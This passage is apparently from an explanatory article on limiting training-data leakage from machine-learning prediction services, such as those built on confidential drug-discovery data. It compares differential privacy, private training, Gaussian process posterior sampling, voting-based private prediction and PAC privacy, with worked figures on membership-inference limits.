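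The provider could prevent this by requiring a cryptographic proof that every encrypted feature is 0 or 1. Kim and Lee note that none of the shuffling systems they examined requires proofs about the client's input. Their other suggestions include keeping the whole calculation encrypted on the server and splitting it between servers that do not cooperate. Both would also hide the distances from the client but require more resources.

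*DECOY* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the encodings that companies use to hide confidential targets from the firm that trains their model. The encoding has to preserve the patterns that the model needs to learn, and an attacker can use the same patterns. Against existing encodings, the paper's attacks had up to 95% less error than guessing the midpoint of the targets' known range. If the company had only added noise, training a model to predict the noisy targets averaged much of it out. *DECOY* also proposes a different encoding that kept these attacks from beating the midpoint guess, with a proof for an idealised version.

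In the kernel service, the server drops the dummies, restores the order and cancels the offsets before it calculates the answer, so the client receives the same prediction and variance as it would without these measures. The membership test and the search for low variance therefore still work. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp acknowledge that the predictions of any encrypted Gaussian process allow this kind of analysis.

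## Can leakage be limited no matter how the service is queried?

Most of the defences described so far fail once an attacker changes the queries or learns how the defence works. Differential privacy limits leakage under any possible attack. It requires adding noise, and the amount depends on whether the provider adds it to every answer or only once, to the model.

### What differential privacy guarantees

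Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into outputs, such as all the answers a service ever gives. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, replacing one record can make an output at most 2.72 times as likely, apart from a small allowance for failure, δ, often set to 10⁻⁵.

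Under this definition, if a candidate record has a 50% chance of being in the training set, no output can raise the odds of membership above exp(ε) to 1 (ignoring δ). With δ included, Zhu and colleagues give the highest possible attack accuracy as 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + exp(ε)). When S is the set of outputs that lead the attacker to flag the record, the definition also limits how many members the attack can find at a given false-positive rate. The table uses δ = 10⁻⁵.

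| ε | Highest accuracy of membership guesses | Most members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.50% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.11% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.08% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.20% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The limit at ε = 1 looks loose in the middle column but strict in the last one. The likelihood-ratio attack found 10.3% of CIFAR-10 members at the last column's false-positive rate when the model had no protection.

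The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a company's data include ten closely related molecules, the guarantee for the group weakens to roughly ε = 10, which is almost no limit. A client could therefore learn that the company is working on that family of compounds, even if no single molecule is exposed.

### Every answer uses up privacy

The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change in a prediction that one record can cause. In the example with three molecules, changing A's target from 2 to −1 changes the prediction for A by 3. A standard formula for bell-curve noise sets its standard deviation to the largest change times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is 4.84 times the change for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Hiding A's target in a single answer would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of about 14.5, while the targets only run from −1 to 2. This makes a kernel model that reproduces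 its targets exactly a poor starting point, and the provider needs a ridge penalty to limit each record's influence.

Suppose the penalty is strong enough that no record can change any answer by more than 0.01. One answer then needs noise of only 0.048. But a client who sends many queries can combine the answers, and the privacy losses add up. This is called composition. In the simplest version, k answers that are each ε-private are together kε-private. Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, quotes a tighter formula for the total:

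ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1)

Here δ′ is an extra chance that the privacy guarantee fails. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, simple addition gives a total ε of 100, while this formula gives 5.3.

With bell-curve noise, the provider can keep the total at ε = 1 by increasing the noise with the square root of the number of queries:

| Queries in total | Noise in each answer |
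|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 |
| 169,000 | 20 |

The noise now grows as fast as an attacker can average it away. But an honest customer who sends one query gets the same noise as the attacker. The provider also has to set the total in advance and stop answering once it is reached. The total has to cover all clients together, because they can pool their answers.

### Training privately, once

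A provider can avoid this growth by making the model itself differentially private. Anything computed from a differentially private model keeps the same guarantee, so the provider can answer any number of queries, or even publish the model.

For neural networks, the usual method is to limit how much each training example can change the model in each training step, and to add noise to every step. This lowers accuracy a lot. Zhu and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 72.32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for networks trained from scratch, compared with 97.37% for their own network without protection. Starting from a network trained on public ImageNet photographs raises accuracy with protection to 94.7%.

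Kernel methods have a further problem because their prediction formula contains the training inputs. Even with noise added to the weights, the formula is still a sum over real records. One solution is a random-features model, which does not store the training inputs. If the provider chooses the model's random layer without looking at the data, it only has to protect the fitted weights.

van der Maaten (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, proves a useful limit for linear classifiers, which also applies to the weights of a random-features model. If every list of features has length at most 1 and the loss is convex, replacing one of N records moves the fitted weights by a distance of at most

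2K / (Nλ)

Here λ is the ridge penalty and K is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for logistic regression with two classes. With 1,000 molecules and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.2. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 to each weight, which gives the prediction noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.97. The prediction is on the log-odds scale, where 0 means 50% and 4.6 means 99%, so the noise is noticeable but doesn't make the prediction useless. With 100,000 molecules, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01, so private training is much easier for a company with a very large dataset.

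Gaussian processes also have private versions. Maciazek describes work by Smith and colleagues that adds noise to the predicted values but treats the training inputs as public, so it does not help a company whose molecules are secret. Honkela and Melkas (2021) protect both inputs and targets by adding noise to an approximate Gaussian process.

### Adding one random function

A random-features prediction is a weighted sum of features, so noise in the weights adds a random combination of those features to every prediction. This combination is a function of the input, and as the number of features grows, it approaches a random draw from a Gaussian process with the same kernel as the model. A provider can therefore skip the random features and add a function drawn from that process directly to an ordinary kernel model's predictions. Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman developed this method, called functional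 perturbation, in 2013.

The noise has to be a random function. If the provider added a new random number to each answer, a client could average the noise away, and if it added the same number to every answer, a client could subtract it. A random function drawn with the model's kernel takes almost the same value at neighboring inputs, so averaging the answers there removes almost none of the noise. Its values at distant inputs are unrelated, so the client can't measure the noise in one place and subtract it in another.

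The proof makes this precise. Let h be the difference between the prediction functions with and without a change to one record. For any list of queries, let h also stand for the column of differences at those queries, and let K be the table of similarities among them. Then

hᵀK⁻¹h ≤ ‖h‖²

The left side measures how clearly the answers reveal the change when the noise has the same kernel. The right side is the squared size of the whole function, which doesn't depend on the queries. For a kernel sum with weights b, it equals bᵀKb, where K now holds the similarities among the records in that sum. If the change adds 0.2 × k(x, x₁), for example, its size is 0.2. A client who queries x₁ sees a difference of 0.2 against the noise there, and no further queries can separate the two cases more clearly.

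The provider can draw the random function's value at each new input when a query arrives, rather than working out the whole function in advance, as long as each value fits all those it drew before. Doing this exactly requires a table of the similarities between all earlier queries. After 169,000 queries, the table has about 29 billion entries, so a busy service would probably use random features instead.

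### Drawing the function from the Gaussian process

Maciazek studies a different source of randomness. A Gaussian process fitted to training data gives a distribution over plausible functions, called the posterior, whose mean is the usual prediction. Instead of returning the mean and variance, the provider can draw one function from the posterior and use it to answer every query. Maciazek proves a privacy bound for this draw without any added noise.

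Two settings matter. The first, σ, sets how widely the plausible functions spread around their mean. The second is r², the number added to the diagonal of the similarity table, which works like a ridge penalty. The bound uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two datasets that differ in one record, this divergence is at most

−ln(1 − α(α − 1)τ²/(1 + τ)) / (2(α − 1)) + (α/2) × (1 + τ)/(1 − (α − 1)τ) × (Δ/σ)²

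Here τ = V/r², where V is the largest variance remaining at any input given the other records, scaled so that the variance before any data is 1. Δ is the largest change that one record can cause in the mean function. α can be any value between 1 and 1 + 1/τ, and the provider chooses the one that gives the smallest ε after a standard conversion.

The second term is leakage through the mean, which a wider spread reduces because Δ is divided by σ. The first term is leakage through the covariance, which describes where the plausible functions vary more or less. This term does not contain σ. A drawn function stays closer to the mean near a training record than elsewhere, and if the provider doubles σ, the function varies twice as much everywhere, so the pattern remains.

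A model with one record shows how strong this second kind of leakage can be. Suppose the target is 0, so the mean reveals nothing, and a client wants to know whether the record is at a certain input or far away from it. The drawn value at that input has variance σ²r²/(1 + r²) if the record is there and σ² if it is not. The client knows σ and can divide by it. These figures follow from Maciazek's formulas, for one drawn function and equal prior odds:

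| r² | Ratio of the two variances | Best possible accuracy, for any σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 68.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 51.3% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 50.1% |

Increasing the regularisation r² therefore protects the record where a wider spread cannot. Maciazek proves that if r² stays fixed, some of this leakage remains even with a very large dataset. The leakage does disappear if the inputs are public and only the targets are secret, because the covariance doesn't depend on the targets.

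Regularisation also weakens the predictions. For a molecule unlike any other in the training data, the mean prediction is only 1/(1 + r²) of its target. With 1,000 records, targets between −1 and 1, σ = 1 and r² = 100, Maciazek's general bound gives ε of about 1.15 for δ = 10⁻⁵, but the model predicts about 1% of an isolated molecule's measured value. Reducing r² to 1 raises the prediction to half the measured value, but ε is then in the hundreds. Broad patterns survive because many similar records can together outweigh the penalty. But a single unusual active compound, which is often what a drug company most wants to find and keep secret, mostly disappears from the predictions.

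### Testing the bound with a membership attack

Maciazek tested these predictions with a version of the likelihood-ratio attack. Each model was trained on ten records with one feature between 0 and 1, and the targets jumped from −1 to 1 at the midpoint. The attacker had to decide whether a record exactly at the jump was in the training set. Maciazek chose this record for its exposure, since the drawn functions depend strongly on data at the jump. The attacker knew the kernel and settings and could generate similar datasets, but did not know the other nine records.

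The results matched the theory. When the provider released one function and only increased σ, the attack still partly succeeded. Increasing r reduced the attack's success to about the level of guessing. The attack did about as well as guessing wherever the bound on ε was below 10. When the provider released more functions from the same model, the attack improved until it did nearly as well as it would with the exact mean and variance. A provider should therefore draw one function and keep it, since each new one adds to the privacy loss.

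Another experiment measured how much limiting leakage reduced the model's usefulness. The model used 100 noisy measurements to estimate where an unknown function was above zero. The score was the overlap between the estimated and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measurement noise relative to signal | ε of the best ordinary settings | Overlap, ordinary model | Overlap, one drawn function with ε below 9 |
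|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2,460 | 0.949 | 0.841 |
| 0.43 | 270 | 0.916 | 0.828 |
| 1.00 | 36 | 0.871 | 0.797 |
| 1.50 | 22 | 0.844 | 0.765 |

When measurements are noisier, the best ordinary model already uses more regularisation, so limiting leakage sacrifices less accuracy. At equal noise and signal, increasing the number of measurements from 100 to 400 reduced the relative gap from 8.2% to 4.2%. Maciazek also proves that, under mild conditions, ε and the prediction error can both approach zero as the dataset grows, if r grows at the right rate.

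The target of ε below 9 is the weak point, because the formal limit on membership accuracy at ε = 9 is 99.99%. The protection seen in the experiment therefore depends on the attacker's limited knowledge. The same ε protects much better against reconstruction. If an attacker has a list of 100 million equally likely candidates for an unknown record, a guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, and at ε = 9 an attack can raise that chance to at most 0.008%, plus δ. Maciazek similarly argues that an ε in the thousands can still prevent the reconstruction of images because there are so many possible images.

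The bound also assumes that the provider chose the kernel and settings without using the private data. Choosing them from that data would use some of the privacy budget too.

### Protecting each prediction separately

Private prediction leaves the model as it is and protects only its answers. A common method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote on every query. One record can affect only one vote, so adding a little noise to the vote count hides the record's effect. The method works with any kind of model, but each answer uses up some of the total privacy loss allowed.

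In 2020, van der Maaten found that private training usually outperformed this approach. On handwritten digits, with ε = 1, δ = 0 and 256 voting models, voting was better for up to about 80 predictions. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 10⁻⁵, private training was better after about five predictions, but both methods did badly. Even at ε = 5, the best private network was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one, which reached 86.6%. Van der Maaten suspected that the accounting overstated the privacy loss by treating every query as a hard one.

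Newer theory assigns less privacy loss to easy queries. If nearly all the models vote the same way, one record can't change the result, so the service can answer with almost no privacy loss. Only close votes add much. An attacker could still send many queries with close votes, so Yan limits how many there can be. After each close vote, the service picks a label at random and rules out every classifier that disagrees with it. With probability at least one half, this removes at least half of the label patterns still possible for the planned queries, so the remaining classifiers eventually all agree on those queries.

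To answer T queries, earlier methods needed a number of training records that grew with √T. In Yan's result, that number grows only with a power of log T if the attacker fixes the queries in advance. For linear classifiers, the result also covers an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, and requires roughly d^5.5 × log T records for d features.

This is a big improvement for enormous numbers of queries but not for a realistic service. With 167 features, d^5.5 is more than a trillion, while the older formula gives about 168,000 records for a million queries. If we ignore the constants in both formulas, the new method would need fewer records only beyond about 3 × 10²³ queries.

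### Matching the noise to the model's stability

Differential privacy has to allow for the worst possible dataset, even if real datasets give much more stable answers. Zhu and colleagues use a different standard, PAC privacy (for "probably approximately correct"), which sets the noise according to how much the answers actually vary. Their service works like this:

1. The provider makes 128 overlapping subsets of its records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. It picks one subset at random and keeps the choice secret.
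2. It trains a model on every subset.
3. For each query, it computes all 128 predictions and measures how much they differ.
4. It takes the secret subset's prediction, adds noise in proportion to that variation, and returns the class with the highest noisy score.
5. It works out what a fully informed attacker would now believe about which subset is in use, and uses those probabilities to measure the variation for the next query.

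The last step is the paper's main theoretical advance. An attacker can choose each query based on what earlier answers revealed, so noise based on the original odds might be too weak. If the provider instead bases the noise on the attacker's current beliefs, the total leakage is no more than the sum of the leakage from each answer, however the attacker chooses the queries.

The measure of leakage is mutual information, the average amount by which the answers change what an attacker believes about the secret subset. The main experiments allow b = 2⁻³² per query. After a million queries, the total is

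1,000,000 × 2⁻³² = 0.000233

If p is the highest possible accuracy of a membership guess, starting from 50%, it must satisfy

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ 0.000233

When p is close to ½, the left side is about 2(p − ½)². This gives p − ½ = √(0.000233/2) = 0.0108, so the limit is 51.08%, as Zhu and colleagues report. At this rate, the service could answer about 477 million queries before the limit reached 73.11%.

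### Why accuracy stays high

For an answer that is a single number, the noise variance must equal the variance of the 128 predictions divided by 2b. With b = 2⁻³², the standard deviation of the noise is about 46,000 times that of the predictions. If even one of the 128 models disagrees, this much noise makes the service in effect pick at random among the classes that the models chose. If all 128 agree, the variance is zero and the answer needs no noise.

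This explains a result that the paper calls surprising. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes as b falls from 2⁻¹⁶ (87.90%) to 2⁻³² (87.79%), because the disputed queries are already random and the unanimous ones stay exact. The table shows accuracy on four of the six datasets:

| Data | Trained on all records | Trained on half, no noise | With b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
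| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |

The method depends on the service returning labels rather than confidence scores. Confidence scores differ slightly between any two models, so they always need noise. When Zhu and colleagues protected the scores instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.41%.

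A kernel regression has the same problem. To keep the accuracy of membership guesses below 73.11% over just 100 queries, a service that returned predicted potencies would need to add noise about 21 times as large as the spread among its models to each answer. Labels would also be less reliable for molecules close to a rare active compound, since models trained with and without that compound would often disagree about them.

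The researchers also attacked the service with the best possible rule for guessing membership from its answers. After a million queries on CIFAR-10, the attack was right 49.85% of the time, no better than chance. With a much looser b of 2⁻¹², the attack identified every member after 600,000 queries. The queries were randomly chosen training photographs. Better queries might have revealed more, but the proved limit covers those too.

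The provider has to train and store 128 models and run all of them for every query. For the CIFAR-10 network, that is about 4.7 billion parameters instead of 36.5 million. With enough hardware, the models can run at the same time, so answers need not take much longer. Each model also trains on only half the data, which may be hard to accept for a company that paid over $1,000 per molecule.

A provider with suitable public inputs does not have to keep running the models forever. Zhu and colleagues had their service label 210,000 public images, kept the about 84,000 whose labels were most likely to be correct, and trained a new network on them. The new network reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and can answer unlimited queries, while membership guesses are correct at most 50.49% of the time.

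### An average guarantee and a worst-case one

Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% limit as equivalent to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The two are equivalent for average accuracy, but attacks that identify a few records with certainty can matter more. Under differential privacy at that level, an attacker could identify a given member with certainty at most 0.001% of the time. The mutual-information limit alone would allow up to 0.067%, because it restricts only average leakage and can permit a rare, complete disclosure if the other outputs reveal almost nothing.

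The two guarantees also assume different things about the attacker. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, even if the attacker knows all the records but one. PAC privacy averages over the provider's random choice of subset and assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about that choice. Each record is in half of the subsets, so an attacker who learns from another source, such as a patent or a former employee, whether a record was used for training can rule out about half of the remaining subsets. If the attacker also knew how the provider had formed the 128 subsets, about a dozen such records would usually be enough to identify the subset used for training, and therefore every other molecule in it.
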